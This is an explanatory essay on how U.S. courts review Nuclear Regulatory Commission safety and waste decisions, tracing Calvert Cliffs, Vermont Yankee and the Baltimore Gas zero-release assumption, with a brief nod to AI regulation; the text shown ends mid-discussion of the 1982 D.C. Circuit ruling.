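# Judicial deference to regulators on frontier scientific risk: the nuclear power cases and what they imply for AI

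## How American courts review decisions about nuclear safety

In American administrative law, deference is a court's practice of upholding a government agency's judgment if it is reasonable, even where the court might have decided otherwise. Nuclear power has tested this practice more than most subjects. Since the 1960s, opponents of reactors have asked federal courts to overturn official judgments about events too rare or too remote to measure, such as a reactor core melting or buried waste escaping thousands of years from now. The judges are generalists with no engineers on their staff, reviewing the work of an agency that employs a great many. American courts have differed over time on how far to trust the agency, and they now face the same question about regulators in disputes about artificial intelligence.

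### Who decides that a reactor is safe

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. Metzger (2005), in *The Story of Vermont Yankee*, calls these duties incompatible. Congress reached the same view in 1974 and abolished the AEC. Since January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency led by five commissioners, has handled licensing. The promotional work eventually moved to the Department of Energy.

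Congress never set a numerical standard for how safe a reactor must be. The Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which the agencies' regulations turned into a requirement that the regulator have "reasonable assurance" that a plant can operate without endangering the public before it may run. The regulator does not have to be certain. Because the standard has no number attached, two honest engineers reading the same studies can disagree about whether a plant meets it. Much of the litigation is about who settles such disagreements.

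Under the traditional procedure, a company applies first for a permit to build and later for a licence to operate, though the NRC now also offers a combined licence. The Supreme Court approved the two-step procedure in 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*, and allowed the AEC to leave some safety questions open at the permit stage if it settled them before the plant ran. NRC engineers review the application, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, advises on the hazards. Anyone the licence would affect may ask for a hearing and raise a specific objection, called a contention. A licensing board of three, usually a lawyer and two scientists or engineers, hears the evidence and decides.

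The losing party may then appeal within the agency. Under the AEC, an appeal board reviewed the licensing board's decision before the commissioners did; today the appeal goes straight to the commissioners. The dispute can go to court only after that appeal. It bypasses the trial courts and goes directly to a federal court of appeals, often the one for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). The court takes no testimony and reviews the record the agency compiled. It can uphold the decision, vacate it (cancel it) or remand it (send it back for more work), but it cannot redesign the plant.

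In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that sorts contested hearings into three tracks by complexity. It aims to complete most hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, whereas earlier ones often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that a hearing will now start soon after a contention is admitted, without waiting for the staff to finish its technical review. The standards for a licence have not changed. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the agency also narrowed the advisory committee's work to novel and safety-significant matters. These changes concern timetable and staffing, but they also affect judicial review, because the hearing and the expert reviews produce much of what a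 court will later read.

### Three statutes and the Calvert Cliffs case

The Atomic Energy Act sets the safety standard, and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) adds a duty to study and disclose. Before any major action, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement (EIS) that describes the likely harm and the alternatives. When the same question comes up at many plants, the agency may settle it once in a generic EIS (GEIS). NEPA does not dictate the decision, so an agency that has seriously considered the harm may still go ahead.

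The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which covers nearly every federal agency, lists the grounds on which a court may overturn an agency's action. It also sets minimum procedures, which differ between rulemaking and adjudication. To make a general rule, an agency usually needs only to publish a proposal, take written comments and issue the final version with a short statement of its basis. Adjudication, which decides a single case such as one reactor licence, can require something close to a trial, with witnesses and cross-examination. When the AEC allowed cross-examination in a rulemaking on emergency cooling systems, the hearings ran to more than 100 days, as Metzger recounts. A rule made on written comments is quicker, and it can settle a question for every later licensing hearing.

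For years the AEC met little resistance in court. It maintained that the law did not let it consider any environmental harm except radiation, and a federal appeals court agreed as late as 1969, when New Hampshire objected to the hot water that a planned reactor would discharge into the Connecticut River. NEPA then required the AEC to consider other environmental harms, but the agency adopted rules that delayed doing so. The rules kept environmental issues out of any hearing announced before 4 March 1971. For plants that already had construction permits, the AEC would not consider environmental effects until their owners applied to operate them. Its licensing boards would independently review the staff's impact statements only if someone objected.

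Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay sued, and in July 1971 the D.C. Circuit struck the rules down in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1971) wrote for the court that NEPA's aims are flexible and may not require a particular result in a given case, but that its procedures are strict and the courts would enforce them.

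Wright began by predicting a "flood of new litigation", and the decision contributed to it. The AEC now had to consider the environmental effects of every plant whose licence was still pending when NEPA took effect. At Midland, Michigan, the judgment came on the last day of a hearing on two proposed reactors, and the agency had to hold another fourteen days of hearings in 1972 on the environment alone. The right to a hearing had long existed, but few people had used it, and most of the citizen groups that did had come without a lawyer. After *Calvert Cliffs* they could turn to Anthony Roisman, who had argued the case, and NEPA gave them grounds to sue over a gap in an impact statement. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) treated the ruling as a warning to all federal agencies. The AEC chose not to appeal, partly to repair its public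 image and partly because it saw little chance of winning.

The opponents had gained a way to make the regulator investigate and record its findings, but not a right to a safer reactor.

### Four things a court may have to review

A lawsuit against a licence or a rule usually bundles several complaints together, and courts do not treat them alike.

One complaint is that the agency misread a statute, as the AEC misread NEPA. For forty years courts deferred on this too. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), they accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court read the APA as still requiring deferential review of an agency's fact-finding and policymaking. It also accepted that Congress may give an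 agency discretion, in which case judges enforce the limits of that discretion. William Schultz, a lawyer who helped to organise the meeting recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025), likewise expected courts generally to keep deferring to the science in a decision. A phrase as open as "adequate protection" looks a lot like a grant of discretion, so *Loper Bright* will probably affect reactor safety less than fields where the dispute is over a definition.

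Another complaint is that the agency skipped a required step, for instance by issuing a rule without notice or a licence without an impact statement. Courts give little ground here, since it takes no engineering to see whether the agency published a document. (Whether judges may demand steps that no statute lists is a harder matter, and the Supreme Court took it up in *Vermont Yankee* in 1978.)

Courts apply a gentler test to disputed facts, which is roughly whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence for them. Some of these facts can be checked by inspecting a site, as with the AEC's 1970 plan to bury waste in salt beds at Lyons, Kansas. By 1972 the agency had to admit that the site was unsuitable, because old oil and gas holes pierced the area and a nearby mine was using large amounts of water to remove salt.

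Nobody can check today whether a sealed salt bed will still hold its waste in ten thousand years, so a court reviewing an agency's prediction can ask only whether the agency reasoned sensibly from what it knew. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about the assumption that buried waste would never escape, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when reviewing predictions of this kind. Scholars call this "super deference".

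These categories overlap. Howard Shelanski, who under President Obama headed the White House office that reviews regulations, gave the example of coal dust at the National Academies workshop. How many silicosis cases occur at a given concentration is a scientific question, but what concentration counts as "dangerous" is a policy question. For a reactor, the scientific question is how likely a meltdown is, and the policy question is whether that likelihood is low enough. The two sides in a case have reason to fight over how a dispute is classified, because the agency does better if the court sees it as one about prediction, and its opponents do better if the court sees a question of law or a missed procedure.

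For policy choices and predictions the usual test is arbitrary-and-capricious review, and its standard statement comes from a case about cars that the Supreme Court decided in the same month as *Baltimore Gas*. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the federal highway safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency, the Court held, must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to the choice. Its decision is arbitrary if

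- it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it; or
- the decision is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

The highway agency lost because, after finding fault with automatic belts that drivers could detach, it scrapped the whole requirement without considering a rule for airbags alone. Courts applying this test review the agency's reasoning, not whether its decision was right. They can therefore strike down a correct decision because the agency didn't explain it, or uphold a well-explained one that turns out badly wrong.

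It may take a very long time to learn whether experts have estimated a reactor's risk correctly. Regulators commonly define risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Suppose experts estimate that a severe accident, one that substantially damages the core and may release radioactive material, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening at a given reactor in a given year, and that it would kill 10,000 people. The risk is then 10,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.1 deaths a year, the same as for a hazard that kills one person every ten years. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the risk is ten times greater, at one death a year. But 100 such reactors running for 20 years make only 2,000 reactor-years, in which one would expect 0.02 accidents at the lower probability and 0.2 at the higher one. The most likely outcome in either case is no accident, so 20 years of experience would do little to show which probability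 is correct.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

By the early 1970s, new health and environmental statutes were bringing many such predictions before the D.C. Circuit. Many people had come to think that agencies served the industries they regulated, and they often cited the AEC as an example. The court's judges agreed that they should examine agencies' work more closely than they once had, but they disagreed about what to examine.

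In *Coping With Technology Through the Legal Process* (1977), David Bazelon, the chief judge, described most judges, including himself, as "technically illiterate." Technical training alone would not solve the problem, because experts also disagree, and they tend to disagree less about observable facts than about what to infer from them. No practical experiment can show who is right about the odds of a reactor catastrophe, since it would mean building 1,000 reactors and watching them for 10,000 years. A judge who picks a side only adds a less informed opinion. A judge can instead require the agency to work openly by letting the people affected take part, disclosing where experts differ and where the data are thin, and keeping findings of fact apart from choices of value. Other scientists can then challenge the facts, the public and its representatives can challenge the values, and mistakes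 remain open to correction.

Bazelon's model was a decision of 1976 by William Coleman, the Secretary of Transportation, to let the supersonic Concorde land in New York and Washington. After public hearings Coleman published an estimate that the flights could add around 200 cases of non-fatal skin cancer a year to the 250,000 or so that Americans already suffered, and concluded that the benefits were worth it. One may think that a bad bargain, but it is at least plain what the bargain was. Bazelon admitted that openness could not guarantee better decisions, and that trial-like procedure is slow. (The Food and Drug Administration had once spent nine years determining how many peanuts belong in peanut butter.)

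Judge Harold Leventhal thought Bazelon's approach came close to giving up on judicial review. He argued that Congress had given agencies sweeping powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them, and that nobody can tell whether an explanation is rational without understanding it. Judges with no scientific training already learned what they needed for patent disputes, and reviewing an agency is less demanding because they do not have to find the right answer. They need enough background to follow the reasoning and notice a gap in it, and they must uphold a rational decision even if they would have made a different one. Leventhal called this the "hard look". In a passage that Metzger quotes, he wrote that no review at all would be better than a "charade" in which the court approves a decision without having tested anything. Several judges also objected to Bazelon's approach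 on legal grounds, because they doubted that they had any authority to impose procedures that neither a statute nor the Constitution required.

Bazelon and Leventhal also disagreed about whether judges should have scientific advisers. Leventhal (1974) had raised the idea in *Environmental Decisionmaking and the Role of the Courts*. Bazelon feared that such an adviser, a single expert with one point of view and private access to the judge, would in effect decide the case.

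Bazelon's and Leventhal's positions each have a weakness. Bazelon wanted courts to make sure that an agency had considered all the relevant information, but a judge has to know some science to know what is relevant. Leventhal's method works well when the agency's reasoning is at fault, for example when it never responded to a study. It helps much less when competent people reason soundly from the same thin data but estimate different odds, because studying the evidence does not obviously leave a judge better placed to decide between them.

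For some years the D.C. Circuit used both methods. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about exhaust standards for cars, it sent the decision back and told the agency to allow some cross-examination, which the APA did not require. In other cases it asked only for a fuller explanation. The judges still disagreed about which method to use when the AEC's rule on nuclear waste came before the court.

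## Vermont Yankee (1978): may a court demand better hearings on nuclear waste?

The dispute over the AEC's waste rule began with one reactor, at Vernon on the Connecticut River. When the agency gave the Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation a permit to build it in 1967, only one environmental group tried to take part in the hearing. Seven joined in when the company applied for its operating licence. That hearing opened on 10 August 1971, less than three weeks after *Calvert Cliffs*, so the AEC could no longer put off considering the plant's environmental effects. The litigation ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), which still limits federal courts' power to tell agencies how to run their hearings.

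### The licence hearing and the waste rule

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a new environmental law group, wanted the agency to consider what happens to fuel after it leaves the reactor. A reprocessing plant can recover plutonium and unused uranium from spent fuel, but this leaves a highly radioactive residue that must be stored. The D.C. Circuit later said that Vermont Yankee would produce about 160 pounds of plutonium waste a year for forty years, and that plutonium must stay isolated for some 250,000 years. The plant's impact statement covered disposal in two sentences, which predicted that it would take up "a certain amount of space", probably somewhere remote, for a very long time.

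The licensing board refused to hear evidence on reprocessing or disposal, and in June 1972 the AEC's appeal board agreed. It accepted that a licensing board had to consider the transport of fuel and waste. But nobody could say which reprocessing plants would take Vermont Yankee's fuel over the next forty years, or what methods they would use, so the appeal board preferred to leave those effects until someone applied to license such a plant. (By then, of course, the reactors would already have made the waste.)

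Objectors were raising the same point at other reactors, and in November 1972 the AEC proposed two versions of a rule to settle it for all reactors. One would have let licensing boards leave out the effects of reprocessing and disposal on the ground that they were slight. The other would have had boards add a fixed set of numbers, Table S-3, to each reactor's cost-benefit analysis. Both relied on a staff report, the *Environmental Survey of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

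The AEC went beyond the APA's minimum of notice and written comments. It released the *Survey* and its background papers in advance, held an oral hearing on 1 and 2 February 1973, let a three-member board question the witnesses, and kept the record open for another 30 days. It refused cross-examination and discovery (the right to demand documents and answers from the other side), and Metzger notes that participants could not suggest questions for the board to ask. Anthony Roisman, who represented a coalition of 79 groups and individuals, objected to these limits. The long hearings on emergency cooling had convinced his clients that only cross-examination and discovery would bring out doubts that second-level staff held and senior officials did not mention. But they seldom named the testimony they wanted to probe, and the AEC later held this against them.

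The *Survey* as first published did not discuss how to dispose of high-level waste. Frank Pittman, who ran the AEC's waste division, addressed this in a 20-page statement at the hearing. He hoped to show that the "bugaboo" of waste was no reason to delay nuclear power. He said the government would build a kind of warehouse and keep canisters of solid waste there, cooled by water, for up to 100 years while it prepared a permanent site. If the cooling system failed, the water would take at least 16 hours to boil, and operators would have about a week for "various corrective actions", which he did not specify. Pittman therefore called a meltdown of the stored waste "incredible". He also said the chance was "very high" that current work would prove salt beds acceptable for permanent disposal within ten to fifteen years, but he did not mention what had gone wrong at Lyons, Kansas. He gave no references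 for the safety studies he described.

One member of the hearing board remarked that the staff had not documented its assumptions with its usual care. The staff answered with a 56-page supplement. Less than two pages of it concerned Pittman's subject, and those corrected four minor errors and omissions. In April 1974 the AEC adopted the table of numbers and declared that it had an "adequate data base". It did not reopen Vermont Yankee's licence, because it considered the effects of the fuel cycle "relatively insignificant".

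### Bazelon and Tamm on the same thin record

NRDC challenged both the licence and the rule, and in July 1976 the D.C. Circuit ruled in its favour on both in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Bazelon's opinion held that NEPA requires the agency to consider waste before it licenses the reactor that will produce it. The agency may do so in a general rule or in each licensing case, but it must do so adequately.

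On the rule itself Bazelon did not dispute Pittman's conclusions. His complaint was that nobody could check them. The *Survey* had done an "even admirable" job on most stages of the fuel cycle, with references to the literature, whereas Pittman's account was "vague, but glowing", and the AEC had brushed aside the criticism of it. Anyone reading it could only take his word or reject it. Where a prediction of this importance lay "on the frontiers of science and technology", Bazelon wrote, the agency had to explore how deep the uncertainty went. (Seven years later, in *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court would use nearly the same phrase as a reason for judges to defer.)

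He then listed ways the agency might create a "genuine dialogue", including informal conferences between staff and objectors, document discovery, limited cross-examination, committees of outside experts who disagreed with one another, and money for the objectors' own research. He did not order any of them. He added that possibly none would be enough, and that the original procedures might also do if the agency applied them more carefully.

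Judge Edward Tamm agreed that the record was too thin to support the rule, but objected to Bazelon's advice, which he compared to a standardised test with answers such as "all of the above" and "none of the above". He thought more procedure would not guarantee a better record, and that the court should instead ask for the documents behind Pittman's statements and the staff's figures. If the agency could produce them, the court should defer to its weighing of the risks; if not, it should strike the rule down as arbitrary. He also suspected that judges who disliked a decision would feel freer to demand another hearing than to call it wrong.

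Bazelon and Tamm differed little in practice. Bazelon insisted that critics be able to answer any new evidence from Pittman, and Tamm conceded that they probably had a right to comment on it, though not to cross-examine him. Bazelon quoted another appeals judge, Henry Friendly, who had observed that it often makes little difference whether a court faults the procedures or the evidence, because the case goes back to the agency either way.

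The suspicion that there was more to learn gained some support in March 1975, when a four-man government task force that included Pittman reported "many technical problems and uncertainties" in reprocessing and waste management, and much higher costs than officials had assumed. Cross-examination in February 1973 might have drawn out some of this, but the task force was writing two years later and may have known more. According to Metzger, the first version of the D.C. Circuit's opinion wrongly faulted the hearing board for not questioning Pittman. The board had questioned him briefly, and when the NRC pointed this out, the court deleted the passage but left its conclusion unchanged.

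The immediate effect was large. The NRC, the AEC's successor, suspended all reactor licensing while it revised the *Survey* and prepared an interim rule.

### The Supreme Court reverses

By the time the justices heard the case, the parties disagreed about what the D.C. Circuit had decided. Vermont Yankee maintained that the lower court had struck down the rule because of the hearing procedures. NRDC told the justices that the lower court had faulted only the record. Yet just after the 1976 decision, NRDC had sent the NRC 13 pages of procedures, including cross-examination, that it thought the decision required. The government at first took both positions in a single brief, because the NRC and the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, read the opinion differently. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the parties had switched sides "as nimbly as if dancing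 a quadrille", a line he borrowed from an older case.

Rehnquist concluded, while admitting some doubt, that the D.C. Circuit had ruled mainly on procedural grounds, and on 3 April 1978 the Court held that the ruling was wrong. The seven justices who took part were unanimous, but their private papers, which Metzger consulted, show that they had disagreed earlier. Justice William Brennan, a friend of Bazelon's, drafted an opinion dismissing the case, because he thought Bazelon had faulted only the record and because the NRC was already rewriting the rule. Rehnquist and three others refused to dismiss it, and Brennan eventually gave up. He and Rehnquist had disagreed more about how to read the D.C. Circuit's opinion than about the law, since Brennan's draft also accepted that judges could only rarely add to the APA's procedures.

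The Supreme Court treated the APA as a political settlement that judges should not reopen. The rulemaking steps listed in the Act are generally the most a court may require, though an agency may offer more. NRDC had argued that the list was only a minimum, and that courts could require more when the facts were complex or the stakes were high. Rehnquist replied that the Senate committee, in its 1945 report, had wanted fuller procedures for matters of great importance but had left the agency to decide when to use them. NEPA did not allow courts to require more either, because its only procedural requirements are those in its text.

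Rehnquist also gave practical reasons. If judges asked afterwards whether an agency had chosen the best procedure, no agency could predict the answer. To be safe, agencies would hold something like a full trial for every rule and lose the speed that made informal rulemaking worthwhile. An agency also has to choose its procedure before anyone testifies, so it makes little sense to judge that choice by the testimony that follows. And a rule need not rest solely on the hearing transcript, so extra hearing rights will not necessarily give it a better basis.

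The prediction about full trials is open to question. Bazelon had cited a 1975 study by the law professor Stephen Williams, who found that earlier D.C. Circuit rulings of this kind had not led agencies to hold full trials. Objectors who won a right to cross-examine mostly did not use it, and settled instead for written explanations of the agency's methods or meetings with its staff. Tamm took a bleaker view of the same study, concluding that the right served mainly as a means of causing delay and bargaining for concessions.

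The Court allowed for exceptions but expected them to be "extremely rare". The Constitution may require more procedure when a decision falls on a few people for reasons particular to them. A court might also be able to intervene if an agency dropped a long-settled practice without justification, though the justices did not decide this. NRDC had pointed to three AEC rulemakings that supposedly allowed cross-examination, but the Court dismissed them as aberrations.

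The Court left open whether the waste rule was lawful. It sent the case back for the D.C. Circuit to decide whether the evidence supported the rule, and told the judges that they were "entirely free to agree or disagree" with Tamm. NRDC could therefore still defeat the rule after losing the argument about hearings. The company had also argued that the NRC could license a reactor without considering waste. The Court declined to rule on that because the NRC itself had given up the position, so the opponents had in effect already won on the issue that started the case in 1971.

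### Midland: how specific must an objector be?

The Supreme Court decided a second case in the same opinion. Consumers Power, a Michigan utility, wanted to build two reactors at Midland, partly to sell steam to a Dow Chemical works across the river. A local group, the Saginaw Valley Nuclear Study Group, filed 119 environmental objections. Seventeen of them concerned energy conservation, since a utility may not need another plant if its customers use less electricity. The licensing board thought it should not ask whether people's ordinary uses of electricity were "proper". The AEC later decided to consider conservation only if an objector met a threshold test. The measures had to be reasonably available and cut demand enough to make the plant unnecessary, and their effect had to be capable of reasonable proof.

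Bazelon rejected that test in the D.C. Circuit's *Aeschliman v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, decided the same day as the Vermont ruling. Under *Calvert Cliffs*, the agency could not wait passively for others to prove a point. Once an objector had raised a plausible alternative, the agency had to make its own preliminary inquiry and explain why it went no further.

The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that an impact statement cannot cover every alternative anyone might imagine and that a court must judge it by what was known when the agency wrote it. The Midland statement dated from March 1972, and federal guidelines did not mention conservation until August 1973. The Court also said that objectors must explain their point well enough to show why it might matter. Saginaw had skipped the environmental hearings, and its lawyer, Myron Cherry, blamed a scheduling conflict with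 the hearings on emergency cooling.

The Court understood the AEC to be asking objectors to show only enough "to require reasonable minds to inquire further". Even this required a local group to do some research first, whereas under Bazelon's approach it could raise a subject and leave the research to the agency. *Calvert Cliffs* had put that duty on the agency because objectors might lack the money and information to carry it out.

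Rehnquist used his sharpest language on a smaller issue. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had written in its letter on Midland that "other problems" described in its earlier reports also needed to be resolved. Bazelon held that Congress wanted these letters to inform the public, and that the licensing board should have sent this one back for an explanation that a layman could understand. Rehnquist adopted the company's description of this as "judicial intervention run riot". He wrote that it "borders on the Kafkaesque" to undo years of review because one report refers to problems discussed in others that anyone could consult. He added that no member of the public had asked for the letter to be sent back. That was somewhat unfair to Saginaw, which had sent the committee more than 300 written questions, partly to find out what the problems were.

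Judge Charles Fahy, who had sat on the Midland panel, complained to his colleagues and to the Chief Justice that the criticism was unfair because the D.C. Circuit had never stopped construction. Consumers Power abandoned the Midland reactors in 1984, after spending about $4 billion, and they never ran.

### What scholars made of the ruling

Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) described the ruling's likely impact as "widely disputed but potentially substantial", and law professors were similarly divided. Antonin Scalia, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, thought the result followed from earlier cases. As Metzger recounts, the Court had held since the 1940s that agencies choose their own methods. Clark Byse of Harvard also supported the ruling, and thought courts could still supervise agencies by examining the substance of their decisions.

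Critics doubted that the Court could credibly appeal to the bargain of 1946. Richard Stewart, writing in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* as Byse, was among those who pointed out that the justices had themselves departed from it by letting many more people sue, and sue earlier, than the drafters of the APA had expected. Byse replied that rules about who may sue, and when, differ from the procedures for making a rule. Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote a standard treatise, went further than Stewart and argued that judges had always built up administrative law case by case, and that the drafters had expected this to continue.

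Byse's distinction is fair, but it does not solve the problem. If agencies in 1978 were using informal rulemaking for decisions far larger and more technical than anyone had foreseen in 1946, a strict reading of the Act gives objectors less protection than the original bargain did. The best answer is that Congress can change the bargain. It had done so for air pollution in 1977, when it wrote many of the D.C. Circuit's extra procedures into the Clean Air Act.

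Nathaniel Nathanson objected more narrowly that the Court was wrong to assume an informal hearing would satisfy the Atomic Energy Act, which promises a hearing in some rulemakings. Scholars also disagreed about the evidence. Stewart and Scalia thought as poorly of Pittman's testimony as Bazelon had, while Stephen Breyer, a Harvard professor who later became a justice, viewed it more favourably. If Pittman's statement was good enough, the rule should have survived under Tamm's approach as well as Rehnquist's. Otherwise, NRDC deserved to win without any new theory about hearings.

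### Did the ruling push judges towards substance?

Metzger argues that *Vermont Yankee* had the perverse effect of pushing judges towards questions they were often badly equipped to answer. Because the Supreme Court had ruled out most complaints about the hearing, judges who doubted a technical rule had more reason to scrutinise the agency's reasoning. Leventhal considered the decision a victory for his side of the argument with Bazelon. Later critics blamed such close review for delaying important rules over minor errors and for driving agencies to compile enormous records to defend their decisions. If they are right, the ruling contributed to much of the delay the Court had hoped to avoid.

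Later litigation in the same case fits the theory. When a revised waste rule came before the D.C. Circuit, Bazelon again struck down the parts on the fuel cycle, this time under NEPA and the arbitrary-and-capricious test (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). Those were the only grounds left to him, although he was the judge who most distrusted judicial review of technical merits.

But close review of substance predated *Vermont Yankee*. Leventhal had been practising it for years, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had itself called for a "searching and careful" inquiry into agency decisions, in a case about a highway through a park. Judge-made procedure also survived the ruling. Courts went on requiring agencies to publish the data behind a proposed rule and not to depart too far from the proposal in the final rule. They based these duties on the APA's brief requirement of notice, a reading that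 Metzger finds implausible. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) the Supreme Court tried to explain what judges may demand. They may insist on an explanation good enough to review, which is a general procedural requirement "of sorts", but may not dictate the specific steps an agency takes to produce one.

Vermont Yankee barred judges from requiring new procedures, which probably left them to rely more on reviewing the substance of rules. The claim that the bar caused them to turn to substance goes too far. The leading cases cannot show how much more judges relied on substantive review after the ruling. Measuring that would require counting how often courts sent rules back on procedural and on substantive grounds before and after 1978.

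The effect on agencies may have mattered more. William Rodgers, another law professor, predicted in 1979 that the decision would discourage them from experimenting with their own procedures, and Metzger agrees that it gave them less reason to. The NRC's behaviour while the case was pending supports this. Worried that a court might reverse it again, the NRC let participants in its next waste hearing suggest questions for the board to put to witnesses, which the AEC had not allowed in 1973.

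## Baltimore Gas (1983): the assumption that buried waste would never escape

While *Vermont Yankee* was before the Supreme Court, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was already rewriting its waste rule, so the judges in the next round of litigation had far more to read than Frank Pittman's 20 pages. A task force had produced a new technical study, and by the NRC's account, a new hearing board had taken evidence from more than twenty participants. But in every version of Table S-3, its table of environmental effects, the NRC assumed that once the repository for high-level waste was full and sealed, none of the waste would ever escape. The parties came to call this the zero-release assumption.

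### How licensing boards used Table S-3

Table S-3 lists the resources used and the pollution produced in fueling a standard 1,000-megawatt reactor for one year and dealing with its waste. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982) reproduces the final version. The NRC listed about 11.4 billion gallons of water and 100 acres of land in temporary use. The radioactive gases released included 400,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of krypton-85 and 18,100 of tritium. The largest radioactive entry, 11 million curies, is for high-level waste and waste containing elements heavier than uranium, and the NRC described its environmental effect only as "Buried at Federal Repository".

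The AEC's original table of 1974 had no entry for the long-term effects of this waste, because the staff expected that someone would develop a way to isolate it. The interim table of March 1977 added the 11 million curies and the note about burial. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later wrote that the interim rule "did not differ significantly" from the original. The final table of 1979 changed a few numbers and kept the assumption. Over the same years, the range of arguments open to opponents widened. The 1974 rule called for "no further discussion" of the fuel cycle's environmental effects, and licensing boards at first took this to rule out discussion of even the illnesses that the gases might cause. By 1979 the NRC had made clear that boards must consider health effects, social and economic effects, and the cumulative effect of many reactors.

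A licensing board had to accept the figures in the table. An opponent could still argue about what they meant, for instance that the amount of krypton listed would make people ill and so the licence should be refused, but not that the buried waste might leak. This limit was not obvious even to the justices. At the oral argument in the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1983), Justice Rehnquist supposed that an opponent could at least say the uncertainty was too great for the plant in question. David Strauss, for the government, seemed at first to agree, but when another justice pressed him he accepted that a board could not hear that argument.

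The assumption of zero release kept the boards from considering the risk that the repository would leak and the risk that it would never be built, which would leave the waste in temporary storage. It is hard to say how many licences this affected. In July 1977 the NRC's appeal board found that the new figures did not change the balance for Vermont Yankee, partly because the plant was already running. The board had questioned whether it had to read the entry as zero when the NRC admitted it was unsure, and it strongly implied that the answer could matter in some cases, but it decided that the NRC had meant zero.

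### Why the NRC entered zero

The technical case came from the task force's report, *Environmental Survey of the Reprocessing and Waste Management Portions of the LWR Fuel Cycle* (Bishop and Miraglia, eds., 1976), which examined one method of disposal in depth. Workers would dig a mine in bedded salt, between 1,000 and 4,000 feet down, fill it with waste over 20 to 30 years and seal it. The task force chose salt because many experts favoured it and some 20 years of research had produced more information about it than about any other rock. A salt formation that has lain undisturbed for millions of years will probably stay that way, and salt flows under pressure, so it tends to close cracks and holes.

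The task force admitted that nobody could run a test lasting a quarter of a million years. Instead it considered what might break the seal, and how often. A large meteor might hit the repository about once in 10 trillion years, with serious consequences for people nearby. Strauss later told the justices that a meteorite a mile and a quarter across would contaminate everything within about 11 miles. He put the chance of a new earthquake fault through a typical site at once in 25 billion years. Waste was more likely to escape through groundwater, but groundwater moves slowly. The NRC calculated that by the time it reached the surface, the most exposed person would receive about as much radiation as from natural background. The most likely event studied was accidental drilling by people who had forgotten the repository was there, about once in 10,000 years. Little waste would escape, and someone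 could plug the hole. The task force concluded that all but the most improbable events would do little harm, and that the risk was therefore small.

On these figures, the zero must have meant "too little to matter" rather than that nothing would ever get out. If drillers hit the repository once in 10,000 years, they would do so about 25 times in the 250,000 years for which the waste stays dangerous. Whether a release is too little to matter depends on estimates of harm as well as probability. The task force was also less sure about unreprocessed spent fuel, which would contain about 100 times as much plutonium as high-level waste and might dissolve more easily, so its long-term risks could be greater.

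The commissioners who adopted the final rule in 1979 were more guarded than their staff. Scientists from the US Geological Survey had testified about gaps in the evidence. A federal review group had told the President that zero release "cannot be assured" and that the political problems might be harder than the technical ones. The commissioners called the evidence "tentative but favorable" and agreed that they could not be certain that they would find a suitable site or that it would perform as expected.

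The commissioners nevertheless kept the uncertainty out of individual licences. Every reactor's waste would go to the same kind of repository, so a board's expertise in one plant and its surroundings would not help it predict the behaviour of salt. If each board considered the question separately, the parties would repeat the same long argument every time, and different boards might reach different answers. The commissioners preferred to settle it once, by adopting the assumption they thought "the probabilities favor". Strauss said at the oral argument that a single public decision by the NRC is easier to see and criticise than many obscure ones by its boards. He also said that the NRC would stop licensing reactors if it lost confidence that the waste could go somewhere safe.

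### The D.C. Circuit's dilemma

NRDC and the State of New York challenged the rule, and in 1982 the D.C. Circuit struck down all three versions by two votes to one. Bazelon, who wrote the main opinion, thought the zero-release assumption could be read in two ways and was unlawful under both.

The assumption might be a finding of fact. Bazelon reasoned that an agency may leave an effect out of an impact statement if it finds no significant risk that the effect will occur, but not if it merely finds the effect unlikely. (A dam with a one-in-ten chance of bursting will probably hold, but nobody would accept a study of the dam that ignored that chance.) Otherwise an agency that was unsure about a harm could escape NEPA by predicting that the harm would not happen. The NRC had itself said that it might not find a site and that the site might not work, so a finding of no significant risk was a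 "self-evident error in judgment".

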